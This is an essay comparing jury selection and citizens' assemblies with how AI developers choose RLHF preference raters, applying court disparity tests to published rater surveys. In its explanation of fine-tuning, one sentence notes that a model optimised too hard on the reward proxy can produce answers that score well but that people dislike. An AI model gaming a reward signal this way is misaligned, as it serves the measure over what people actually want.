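# Jury selection and sortition as models for choosing the people who rate AI outputs

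## Juries, citizens' assemblies and AI raters: how each is made up

Developers train AI chatbots partly on the judgments of lay people, who read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Researchers call these raters annotators or labelers. Their choices shape how the chatbot answers other people's prompts, most of which no rater will ever see. How should a developer pick its raters, and should the developer be the one who picks them?

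Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the choice of raters into smaller questions: how many the task needs, what qualifications they should have, whether to draw them at random or make sure they represent the wider population, and whether to remove a rater who keeps giving unexpected answers. Courts and citizens' assemblies already have procedures that answer most of these questions. Courts give decisions to jurors with no legal training, and have detailed rules for finding and summoning them and for dismissing some of them. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on a public question, choose their members by sortition, or lottery. Both institutions select a panel, the group that serves, from a pool of possible members.

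### How comparisons train a model

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, so it continues text well but answers questions rather poorly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this initial training, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

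Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training. Before RLHF, the developer usually trains the model on many example questions with good answers, so that it learns the format. RLHF then uses the raters' comparisons in three steps.

The model produces several answers to a prompt, and raters rank them by preference. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six preference comparisons (choices of the better of two answers), and ranking nine yields 36. When several raters judge the same answers, the developer also has to combine their verdicts, for example by majority.

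Next comes the reward model, a second model that learns to predict what the raters would choose. It takes in a prompt with an answer and returns a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues tied the scores to the comparisons through a simple rule: the further one answer's score lies above another's, the likelier a rater is to prefer it. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers,

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

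If two outputs have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a probability of about 73 percent, and a three-point lead about 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no separate term for truth or good sense, so these affect the score only to the extent that the raters favored them.

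In the last step, fine-tuning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step without any human labels, because the reward model replaced the raters. They also penalized the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and a model trained too hard to raise it can produce answers that score well but that people don't like.

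Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' pairs.

Either method is only part of how a modern developer trains a model. Lambert describes RLHF as one component among several, alongside training on worked examples and on tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. Preference training mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to put into numbers. The choice of raters is likely to matter most in these areas, since no program can check their judgments.

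### From a public list to a sworn jury

In the United States, Congress has set out in law most of the steps for choosing federal juries. Under the U.S. Code (2009), parties entitled to a jury have a right to one "selected at random from a fair cross section of the community". Citizens have a right to be considered for service and a duty to serve if summoned. No court may exclude a citizen because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin or economic status. The fair cross-section requirement, which was still in the U.S. Code in July 2026, applies to the pool and to how names are drawn from it, but does not guarantee that the final jury will mirror the community.

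Each district court writes its own selection plan, which a reviewing panel of judges must approve. The court's clerk runs the process under a judge's supervision, either alone or with a citizen commissioner who must not belong to the clerk's political party.

Jury selection begins with a source list, from which the court takes names. According to the U.S. Courts' public guide *Juror Selection Process*, all federal courts use voter lists, and add others, such as lists of licensed drivers, where voters alone would not give a representative cross-section. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, for instance, combines voters with licensed drivers who are adult citizens. Using a public register helps prevent a pool of volunteers or the clerk's acquaintances. Courts add further lists because people missing from the register could not otherwise be selected.

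The court uses these lists to fill what the statute calls a master jury wheel, now often a database. The wheel must normally hold at least half of one percent of the listed names, and never fewer than a thousand, with every county represented roughly in proportion. The court must empty and refill it at least every four years so that newcomers and people who have just come of age can be drawn. The clerk or a judge then draws names at random, so neither officials nor the parties choose which individuals are drawn.

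Qualification and summons follow, though not always in the same order. In southern Texas the court first mails a questionnaire, puts the names of qualified people into a further wheel, and draws from that wheel at random when it needs to send summonses. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Public Notice Regarding the Method and Manner of Random Jury Selection* describes a single draw, after which the court sends out both documents. Either way the legal tests are few. A juror must

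- be a citizen of at least eighteen who has lived in the district for a year,
- speak English, and read and write it well enough to complete the form,
- have no mental or physical infirmity that would prevent satisfactory service, and
- have no pending charge or past conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unless the state has restored the person's civil rights.

These tests exclude people who could not follow the trial or whom the law considers unfit, and they leave the clerk little room for personal preference. Active-duty soldiers, police officers and firefighters are among those exempt regardless of their answers.

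Anyone who ignores a jury summons without good cause risks a fine of up to $1,000, up to three days in jail, community service, or a combination of these. Compulsion keeps the pool from shrinking to people with free time and an interest in trials. The same penalties apply to anyone who lies on the questionnaire to avoid or secure service. The court can temporarily excuse a person for undue hardship or extreme inconvenience. It then summons them again or, if its plan provides for this, puts their name back in the wheel. Nobody has to attend for more than thirty days in two years, except to finish a case.

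When a trial needs a jury, court staff bring a group of summoned people, called the venire, to the courtroom. The venire is larger than the jury so that the court can lose some members and still fill every seat. Neither side has helped choose who is in the venire.

In voir dire, which follows the lottery, the judge and often the lawyers ask prospective jurors about themselves and about matters close to the case. Gallatin County's *The Jury Selection Process*, a guide for jurors in Montana, says the purpose is to find out whether anyone has a personal interest in the case or some other reason for not being impartial. Jurors have to answer truthfully, but may ask to discuss a sensitive question with the judge in private. Voir dire addresses a weakness of the lottery, which sometimes picks people with ties to the case, such as a relative of the defendant.

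A lawyer who hears a worrying answer can make a challenge for cause, which asks the judge to remove the person for a stated reason, such as a bias the lawyer can point to. The judge decides whether the reason is good enough. Each side also has a limited number of peremptory challenges, which remove people without a stated reason and so let a party act on a suspicion it cannot prove. Someone removed from one case may sit on another jury if the ground for removal would not matter there.

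The statute also constrains the court. The clerk must record the specific reason whenever anyone drops out. A judge who excludes someone as a threat to the secrecy or integrity of deliberations must make that finding in open court and explain it to a council of senior judges, and no more than one percent of the people who returned their forms may be excluded this way. Before voir dire starts, the parties can object that the court departed from the selection rules. If the departure was substantial, the judge must halt the case until the court has a properly selected jury.

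The people who remain take an oath to do their task, and the trial can start. The judge tells them what the law is, and they decide only what happened. For example, if a crime requires that the defendant knew of the offense, the judge explains that requirement and the jury decides whether the evidence proves that the defendant knew.

English courts rarely question jurors, and a party who objects to one needs a solid reason, such as the juror knowing the defendant. In Canada, a party who wants to challenge jurors as partial must first satisfy the judge that the concern is realistic. Both countries have abolished peremptory challenges.

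### A citizens' assembly, in the same order

A citizens' assembly has no power to summon people, so its organizers have to invite them. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, describe the usual procedure. For a panel of, say, a hundred people, the organizers invite thousands of residents at random, and those who agree to take part form the pool. Like the court's first draw, random invitations keep organizers from simply asking people they know, and they reach residents who would never have answered a public call.

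The volunteers, however, are unlikely to resemble the population. If the subject is climate change, people who care little about it are less likely to give up several days to discuss it. So the organizers collect details about each volunteer, such as age, gender, education, place of residence and sometimes opinions, and set quotas. A quota is a lower and an upper limit on how many panel members may share a characteristic. If 18 percent of the population is "not very concerned" about climate change, the organizers might require between 16 and 20 such people on a panel of a hundred. A lottery then picks the members from among the volunteers, under rules that let through only panels within every quota. (How to design that lottery is a mathematical problem of its own.)

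The quotas correct for an unrepresentative pool of volunteers, and the lottery guards against the suspicion that someone chose the members for their views. Flanigan and colleagues describe a case that gave grounds for such suspicion. An employee working on the Irish Citizens' Assembly in 2017 and 2018 recruited seven participants through personal connections, and opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased.

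Screening therefore has a different purpose in citizens' assemblies than in a courtroom. Lawyers ask about opinions to remove jurors who cannot set them aside, whereas assembly organizers may ask about opinions to include people who hold them.

Once selected, the panel meets over several days. Members hear and question experts, argue with one another, and then answer a poll or write joint recommendations. They are usually paid something for taking part. Elected officials can normally decline the panel's advice, while a court ordinarily enters judgment on a jury's verdict.

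AI raters are chosen in fewer steps than jurors or assembly members. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, selecting them with their own screening test. The table uses this project as its example of AI practice.

| | US federal jury | Citizens' assembly | AI raters (OpenAI, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Voter lists, often with other public lists; random draw | Random invitations to thousands of residents; those who accept form the pool | Contractors from a freelance marketplace and a data-labeling company |
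| Compulsion | Yes, with penalties for ignoring a summons | None; members volunteer | None; raters take paid work |
| Screening | Legal qualifications, voir dire, challenges | Quotas on demographic traits and sometimes attitudes | Performance on a screening test |
| Who controls the screening | The clerk and judge under a statute; each side through its peremptory challenges | The organizers, who set the quotas; a lottery picks the members | The developer |
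| Task | Decide the facts of one case | Deliberate on a public question and advise | Compare a model's answers, prompt by prompt |

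## How raters are recruited today, and how the pool fares under the courts' test

AI developers hire raters from among people who already do paid online work, test or watch the applicants, and keep the ones whose work they like. They have no equivalent of a court's source list. The result is a convenience sample, a group that was easy to reach, and nobody knows any given person's chance of being selected. The early papers on RLHF describe this recruitment in some detail, but developers have published much less about it since.

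### The teams behind the early models

The 40 or so contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, had to pass a four-part screening test. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether candidates agreed with the researchers on which text was sensitive and how answers should be ranked, and how well they wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive content about many kinds of people, but it could not hire on demographic criteria "for legal reasons", so it relied on what candidates said they knew. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results.

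They kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who do the work full-time. To save money, they had a single rater judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion to reveal a disagreement.

Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen were under 35 and none was 65 or over. Seventeen had a university degree. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian and six as white. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the team was "clearly not representative" of the people who would use or be affected by the models.

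OpenAI checked whether the screening test had produced a team with unusual tastes. It hired a second set of raters who had not taken the test or contributed training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. In a related experiment, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of raters whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6 percent of the choices of other raters. These results suggest that the test did not skew the team's tastes much, but both sets of raters came from the same two suppliers, so the comparison could not show how the suppliers' workers differ from everyone else.

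Anthropic took a looser approach. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it recruited raters mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers invited US workers with "master" status, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record on the platform. They had also tried general and international workers, but spot checks suggested that their data was considerably worse, though the researchers did not study the difference systematically.

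The researchers evaluated only the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data. They judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and drew up a list of "select" workers whom they kept for the rest of the project. They later hired on Upwork as well, with similarly light vetting. The researchers did not drop raters for disagreeing with them.

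Anthropic's raters also had more to decide than OpenAI's. Most of the prompts in OpenAI's comparisons came from its customers, whereas Anthropic's raters wrote their own messages to the model and largely used their own idea of what "helpful" meant. The choice of raters therefore affected which questions the model practiced on as well as which answers won. (OpenAI's customers were hardly a cross-section either. Most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks.)

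*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documents, reports that Anthropic's raters were 68 percent white and split almost equally between men and women. About 80 percent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 percent had a degree.

A larger Anthropic project paid people to red team its models, which means trying to provoke harmful answers. At each turn, the rater picked the more harmful of two answers. The project recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). About 50 people carried out roughly 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks, an average of about 620 each, compared with an average of fewer than 30 for each of the others.

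Each juror has one vote, no matter how much they talk. But when a developer gives every comparison equal weight in training, a rater's influence grows with the number of comparisons they complete. A team of 324 can look broad even if a few dozen of its members make most of the judgments.

Other developers published similar profiles in these years. OpenAI's earlier paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports a survey of 21 raters, who were more likely to be white and American. It also argues that raters should include members of the groups a model affects, particularly on tasks where people may disagree about what the model should do. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a model for open-ended conversation, acknowledges that the model's raters may not fully reflect its users and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Of the American raters who judged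 the safety of its answers, 77 percent had a degree.

### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis read the public documentation for six model families from five companies, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. One of his ten questions was how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters. The table shows what he found.

| Developer | Earlier documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
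| OpenAI (GPT) | 2022: number of raters, suppliers, screening criteria, survey | GPT-4 onwards: nothing further |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2022: platforms, selection method, demographics | Claude 3 and 4: unnamed "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers |
| Google (Gemini) | 2023: considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" projects, without saying which | Nothing further |
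| Google (Gemma) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meta (Llama) | 2023: tests of reading, writing and agreement with guidelines; no number of raters or demographics | Llama 4: human data from unnamed vendors, mixed with synthetic data |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the entry for Meta is uncertain, because the tests it describes were for people who wrote example answers. Chalkidis could not tell whether the people who compared answers also took them.

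A company with a blank in this table may balance its teams of raters carefully and treat the details as a trade secret, but outsiders cannot tell. The reasons for companies' choices are just as hard to find. Coyne (2026) found that the justifications in technical reports are often partial, implicit or missing. Academic researchers have shown that fuller disclosure is possible, for example with the PRISM dataset, which describes its participants in detail.

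Two changes in the work also affect who rates. The first is a move towards specialists. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off at least 500 people who labeled data for its chatbot, Grok. The company was cutting back on generalists and planned to make its team of specialists, in fields such as science, finance and medicine, ten times larger. A chemist can judge an answer about chemistry better than a layperson can. But a job that requires professional knowledge of medicine or finance will rarely go to somebody without a degree, so hiring specialists narrows the pool further. This matters more if the specialists also decide how the chatbot should talk about religion or grief than if they only check answers in their own field.

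The second change is that AI models now do some of the rating. A developer writes a set of principles, asks a model which of two answers fits them better, and trains on the model's choice. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI and says that it makes explicit the values that human ratings would leave implicit. Chalkidis notes that its principles draw partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In its report on Llama 3, Meta says that "most of our training data is model-generated", although this covers more than comparisons. When a model makes the comparisons, there is no rater to recruit, and the people who matter are those who write the principles. Chalkidis concludes that in all six families the development team most likely chose the objectives on the company's behalf. Replacing raters with a model therefore moves decisions from a small, unrepresentative group to one that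 is probably even smaller.

The federal jury statute lets the parties in a case inspect and copy the selection records while they prepare a challenge to the jury pool. Chatbot users have no such right to rater selection records, so most of the rater pools that outsiders can test date from 2022 or earlier.

### What a defendant has to show

The courts' test comes from *Duren v. Missouri*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1979. The Sixth Amendment to the Constitution promises criminal defendants an impartial jury, and the Court had already held, in *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), that this includes a jury drawn from a fair cross-section of the community. In *Duren* it said what a defendant must show to establish a violation:

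1. The group missing from the pool is a "distinctive" group in the community.
2. Its share of the venires is not fair and reasonable in relation to its share of the community.
3. The shortfall is due to systematic exclusion in the jury-selection process.

Billy Duren's case concerned a Missouri rule that let any woman decline jury service by asking. Jackson County's questionnaire for prospective jurors included instructions for women to opt out, and the summons gave them another chance. If a woman neither returned the summons nor turned up, the county treated her as having claimed the exemption.

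Women made up 54 percent of the county's adults. Over eight months between June 1975 and March 1976, they made up 26.7 percent of the 11,197 people the county summoned and 14.5 percent of the 5,119 who appeared. Duren's jury came from a group of 53 people, five of them women, and all twelve jurors were men.

The Court readily found that Duren had met the first two parts of the test. On the third, it relied on evidence that the gap had appeared in every weekly venire for nearly a year and that women had dropped out at the stages where the county let them opt out. Duren did not have to prove that anyone wanted to keep women off juries, only that the procedure had this effect.

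A state can still defend itself by showing that the rule that caused the shortfall clearly serves a significant interest. Missouri argued that women were needed at home. The Court accepted that a state may want to protect people who look after children, and suggested that an exemption for them would probably be lawful. Exempting all women went much further than that purpose required.

The fair cross-section requirement does not extend to the final jury, so Duren could not have won his case just by showing that all twelve of his jurors were men. One reason for this limit is that random draws from a fair pool often produce unrepresentative juries. If a group makes up 10 percent of the pool, a random draw of twelve people will include none of its members about 28 percent of the time. If courts required every jury to match the community, they would have to give up random selection or throw out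 many properly selected juries.

### Three measures of a shortfall

*Duren* does not say how large a gap has to be before it stops being fair and reasonable. Courts mostly rely on three measures.

Absolute disparity is the group's share of the community minus its share of the pool. For the women of Jackson County it was 54 − 14.5, or 39.5 percentage points. The measure is easy to understand but can understate the exclusion of small groups. Some courts have regarded a disparity below ten points as too small to matter, and by that standard a county could exclude every member of a group that makes up 9 percent of its population.

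Comparative disparity divides the absolute disparity by the group's share of the community. In *Duren* this gives 39.5 / 54, or 73 percent, so women were 73 percent less likely to be in the venires than under proportional selection. This measure has the opposite weakness to absolute disparity, because it can exaggerate the underrepresentation of small groups. If a group makes up 1 percent of the community and a pool of 50 happens to include none of its members, the comparative disparity is 100 percent, even though there may be nothing wrong with how the pool was selected.

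The two measures can suggest quite different degrees of underrepresentation. In *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010), Black residents made up 7.28 percent of the people eligible for jury service in a Michigan county and 6 percent of the jury pool. The absolute disparity of 1.28 percentage points sounds trivial, but the comparative disparity was 18 percent. The Supreme Court remarked that every available measure is imperfect and declined to choose one.

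The third measure asks how likely a gap is to be the result of chance. If a court selects n people at random from a community in which a group's share is p, it should expect to draw n × p members of that group. The actual number will vary from one draw to the next, and the standard deviation describes the typical size of that variation:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

Dividing the shortfall by the standard deviation shows how unusual it is. The Supreme Court used this calculation in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries (the juries that decide whether to bring charges) in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 percent of the county's population. Over eleven years, 339 of the 870 people the county summoned for grand jury service were Mexican American.

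With random selection, the expected number would have been 870 × 0.791, or about 688. The standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The actual number was 349 lower, a gap of about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted that in samples of this size, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It put the probability of a gap as large as Hidalgo County's at less than 1 in 10^140.

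The dissent objected that not everybody in the county could have served, since grand jurors had to be able to read and write. The majority answered by looking only at people over 25 with some schooling, of whom about 65 percent were Mexican American. The same calculation then gives a gap of about 16 standard deviations, still far too large to be chance. A developer might make the same objection about raters, and the answer should again be to compare the raters with people who could do the job and see how much of the gap remains.

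Hidalgo County did not draw its grand jurors by lot. A judge appointed a few commissioners, who chose people they considered suitable. This is much closer to how AI developers hire raters than Jackson County's random selection. Partida's claim also rested on a different part of the Constitution, the guarantee of equal protection, which required him to show intentional discrimination. The size of the gap helped him prove it because the commissioners had so much freedom to choose.

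### The same arithmetic for raters

Applying these measures to a pool of raters requires choosing the community it should reflect, which depends on what the raters are for. American adults aged 25 and over can serve as an example for InstructGPT's raters. Ganguli and colleagues give the census figure for people with at least a college degree as 32.9 percent, which leaves 67.1 percent without one. A random draw of 19 people from that community would include about 12.7 without a degree on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. In OpenAI's survey, two people out of 19 had no degree.

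The table compares this with the two court cases and with Anthropic's red-team survey, in which 40 of the 115 respondents had only a high school education or some college. The Court did not calculate standard deviations in *Duren*, but the formula is the same.

| Pool | Group | Share of community | Share of pool | Absolute disparity | Comparative disparity | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
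| *Duren* venires | Women | 54% | 14.5% | 39.5 points | 73% | 57 |
| *Castaneda* summonses | Mexican Americans | 79.1% | 39.0% | 40.1 points | 51% | 29 |
| InstructGPT raters (19 surveyed) | People without a degree | 67.1% | 10.5% | 56.6 points | 84% | 5 |
| Anthropic red team (115 surveyed) | People without a degree | 67.1% | 34.8% | 32.3 points | 48% | 7 |

By the first two measures, people without a degree were more underrepresented among InstructGPT's raters than women were in Jackson County's jury pools. The gap looks much smaller on the third measure only because so few people answered the InstructGPT survey, since that measure grows with the sample size as well as the shortfall. The third measure is higher for the red team than for InstructGPT's raters, despite a much smaller shortfall, because more people answered the red team's survey.

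A legal challenge based on these numbers would probably still fail, because the missing group has to be distinctive. The Supreme Court has recognized women and racial and ethnic minorities as distinctive groups. Lower courts have generally refused to add young adults or people with less education, as a federal appeals court did in *Anaya v. Hansen* (1986). They worry that almost any group could otherwise claim a place in the pool. But a developer has no reason to consider only the groups that courts recognize. If people with and without degrees tend to prefer different answers, a team with hardly anyone from the larger group will train a different chatbot than a representative team would.

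The surveys provide less evidence about the groups that the law does protect. Women made up 44 percent of InstructGPT's respondents, which is well within one standard deviation of half. In the red-team survey, only one of the 115 respondents chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", while the 2020 census put the Hispanic share of the US population at 18.7 percent. If the two figures were comparable, the gap would be about five standard deviations. But the red-team survey counted each person under a single heading, whereas the census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race. A Hispanic respondent who also identified as white may have chosen "White", and the published figures don't show how many did.

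As for systematic exclusion, several of the recruitment rules would qualify, since they shut people out every time the developer hires:

- **Platform membership.** Someone who has never signed up with Upwork, Mechanical Turk or a data-labeling company has no chance of selection. A court that relied on a list with gaps like these would have to add others.
- **Location.** Anthropic's restriction to the United States excludes nobody if the community is the American public, and most people if it is everyone who uses the chatbot.
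- **Track record.** Master status on Mechanical Turk favors people who have already done a lot of this work.
- **Qualifications.** A rule that raters must have a degree or professional experience excludes most adults outright.
- **Similarity to the developer.** OpenAI's test favored people who agreed with its researchers, which excludes no group by name but could do so in effect.

There is good reason for some of these rules. Federal jurors must read and write English, and so must raters who compare English answers. Anthropic's reason for hiring only in the United States was weaker because it rested on spot checks. To meet the courts' standard, a developer would need to measure how much quality differs between countries, and then consider whether a writing test could address the difference without excluding whole countries.

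It is harder to say whether self-selection counts as systematic exclusion. A developer could argue that a retired farmer is free to join Upwork and has chosen not to. Women in Missouri were also free to serve, and the state still lost, but it had made opting out easy for women in particular, whereas a freelance platform is open to men and women on the same terms. The defendant in *Berghuis* also complained that the county excused people for whom service would be a hardship and did not follow up with those who failed to respond. The Court replied that its earlier decisions had not clearly established that such practices amount to systematic exclusion. Low pay or irregular hours that deter some groups more than others would probably raise the same unsettled question.

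These conclusions rely too heavily on 19 survey responses. About 21 of InstructGPT's raters did not answer, and nobody knows how they differed from those who did. If none of them had a degree, the full team would have included 23 people without one, against an expected 27, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. This is unlikely, but the survey cannot rule it out. The survey is even less informative about small groups. If a group makes up 5 percent of a community, 38 percent of random samples of 19 will contain none of its members, so a group's absence from the results is only weak evidence that it was underrepresented.

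Chalkidis lists 53 percent of the raters as based in Southeast Asia, but that figure is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The published results also cover nationality, but not where the raters lived.

The survey also covers the wrong stage, because the *Duren* test is about the pool and OpenAI surveyed the people it had already chosen. The shortfall began with the platform if Upwork's applicants were mostly graduates, and otherwise the screening test caused it. OpenAI would have to fix these problems in different ways, and it would need a profile of everyone who applied to tell which it had.

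Finally, a headcount cannot show whose judgments trained the model. For that, a developer would have to link each rater's background to the number of comparisons they made. Ganguli and colleagues could not do this for their red team because they collected the demographic data anonymously to protect participants.

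## What the raters are for, and when a lottery suits that purpose

Whether raters should resemble the public depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne argues that raters can extend the developer's own judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of a population. Choosing raters by lottery is pointless if they are meant to extend the developer's judgment, but it is one of the few things that could give them a claim to public authority.

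### Coyne's three roles

Raters who extend the developer's judgment stand in for staff who lack the time to compare every answer. These raters should choose what the staff would have chosen, and the staff can overrule any comparison they think is wrong. The developer should therefore hire people who tend to agree with it and drop those who often disagree. Coyne places InstructGPT here, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Their screening test suited that aim because it rewarded agreement with the researchers. He adds that complaints about unrepresentative raters are misplaced in this role, because one would expect such a team to resemble AI designers.

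Raters who supply evidence know something that the developer doesn't. If it is a fact, such as the correct dose of a medication, the developer should look for experts. If it is what a community thinks, such as whether people find certain song lyrics offensive, the usual method is to ask a representative sample, whose members need no special qualification. Harm is more complicated because people often foresee harms to their own group that outsiders miss. The developer may therefore need a wide range of raters, even if the mix doesn't match the population. Coyne classifies the raters in Anthropic's 2022 project as supplying evidence, since the researchers let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

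Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, whether or not anyone can show that they are right. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but he thinks choosing to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy, on which a developer should seek binding public input. A lone rater has no such authority. He argues that a group might have some if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decision. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

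| Role | Example | Whom to choose | Use of a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developer would | None |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | People with the relevant knowledge | Only to choose among qualified people |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | A representative sample | Gives an unbiased sample |
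| Authority | Should the chatbot take a position on a political controversy? | A random, representative group | Supports the group's claim to decide |

Coyne calls it flatly inconsistent to treat raters both as an authority in their own right and as an extension of the developer's judgment. Representative raters' judgments count only because the raters are independent of the developer. If the developer hires people for agreeing with it, trains them on its own worked examples and overrules them when they differ, their ratings will mostly reflect its own opinion.

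Even a lenient filter can have this effect. Suppose that 30 of 100 randomly selected people hold a view that the developer rejects. If half of them and 90 percent of the others pass a screening test, 78 people remain, and the share who hold the view falls from 30 percent to 19 percent (15 people). Dropping raters who disagree with one another causes a similar problem, because people with different values ought to disagree.

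The instructions also have to fit the raters' role. Raters who are asked "Which best fits company policy?" have to apply the developer's judgment, while those who are asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" provide evidence about a community. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, which leaves open whose standard they should apply. Coyne suspects that vague instructions like these partly explain why raters often agree so little.

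He recommends separate rating processes for different qualities, so that a company could decide its chatbot's tone itself and leave political controversies to a representative panel. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much weight each quality gets when the qualities conflict.

### Which community the panel should represent

A federal court draws its jurors from the district or division where it sits, so the law determines which community a jury pool should reflect. A chatbot has no district, so its developer could choose raters from one country, from its users, or from everyone its answers affect.

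A lottery is easiest to organize within a single country. The country may already have a voter list or population register, and most of its residents can work in a common language. But the raters' preferences would also shape answers to people in other countries, who may have different ideas about religion, politeness or free speech.

Drawing raters from the product's users would also be simple, since the developer has a list of accounts. Users know what they want from the chatbot, but the list leaves out people who cannot afford the product and people who are affected without using it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer summarizes with a chatbot. Users' interests can conflict with those of the people affected. A user who wants help with a cruel message about a neighbor will prefer an answer that provides it, and the neighbor would presumably prefer a refusal.

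DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, starts from the idea that AI affects everybody. Because not everyone can take part in every decision, it proposes rotating the responsibility through sortition. But no register lists everyone in the world, and a panel of 100 that reflected the world's population would include about four Americans and nobody from most countries.

The raters' role narrows the choice of population to draw them from. If a developer wants to know whether a phrase is offensive, the relevant community is the people who would read or hear it, so the developer could convene a separate panel for each country or language. Giving raters the authority to decide a question is more demanding, because that authority depends on their representing the people who must live with the decision. A panel of Americans would have little standing to decide how a chatbot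 discusses a Kenyan election with Kenyans.

### The case for a lottery

Supporters of sortition usually have governments in mind. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with twenty assemblies, each made up of 450 people chosen by lot and devoted to a single subject such as trade or health care (Greene, 2026, a review of Guerrero's book *Lottocracy*). On a University of Virginia School of Law podcast, Guerrero cited voters' ignorance and the difficulty of holding elected officials to account as reasons to look beyond elections. His argument and similar ones rest on several premises, some of which apply better to raters than others do.

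One premise is that a lottery stops anyone from picking friendly judges. The political theorist Peter Stone calls this its "sanitizing effect". *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), a blog post on his book of the same title, explains that a lottery keeps all reasons, good and bad, out of a decision. That makes sense if bad reasons are likely to influence the decision and somebody can deal with the good ones separately, as courts do when they test whether jurors can read English. The premise applies well to raters because AI developers have an obvious stake in what raters prefer. They want to please customers and avoid scandal, and they may want their own company treated gently.

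But a lottery only controls who sits on the panel. The developer still pays the raters, writes their instructions and chooses the prompts. In *The Oasis and the Mirage*, the political theorist Théophile Pénigaud de Mourgues describes two French citizens' assemblies he observed. Members were compliant towards the organizers and largely unaware of how much the organization influenced their work, and he calls the facilitators the true "masterminds" of the deliberations. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, another review of Guerrero's book, points out that powerful interests could capture randomly selected legislators. Guerrero proposes safeguards, but the reviewer asks why they would not work equally well for elected legislators.

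Narrow tasks probably leave less room for such influence. Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* criticizes proposals to give randomly selected citizens open-ended legislative work, and argues that they should oversee officials instead. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, a summary of research organized by Gil Delannoi, Oliver Dowlen and Stone, similarly finds that random selection contributes most when it supplies impartial guardians of a democratic system.

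Preference comparisons are narrow in this sense, since the model writes both answers and the rater only chooses between them. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper, defends this division of labor. It proposes that elected politicians write competing bills and large random juries choose among them, just as ordinary people can tell whether a film is entertaining without being able to make one. A reader of the draft replied that the politicians could keep popular ideas from ever reaching a jury. Raters are limited in the same way, because they cannot choose a frank answer if the model offers two evasive ones.

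Another premise is that a random panel resembles the public. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, cite Guerrero's figures for the US Congress to show how far elections fall short of this. Nearly half the members were worth over a million dollars, and more than 80 percent were male. Landa and Pevnick criticize sortition, but they accept that elections tend to favor people with money or some other way to stand out.

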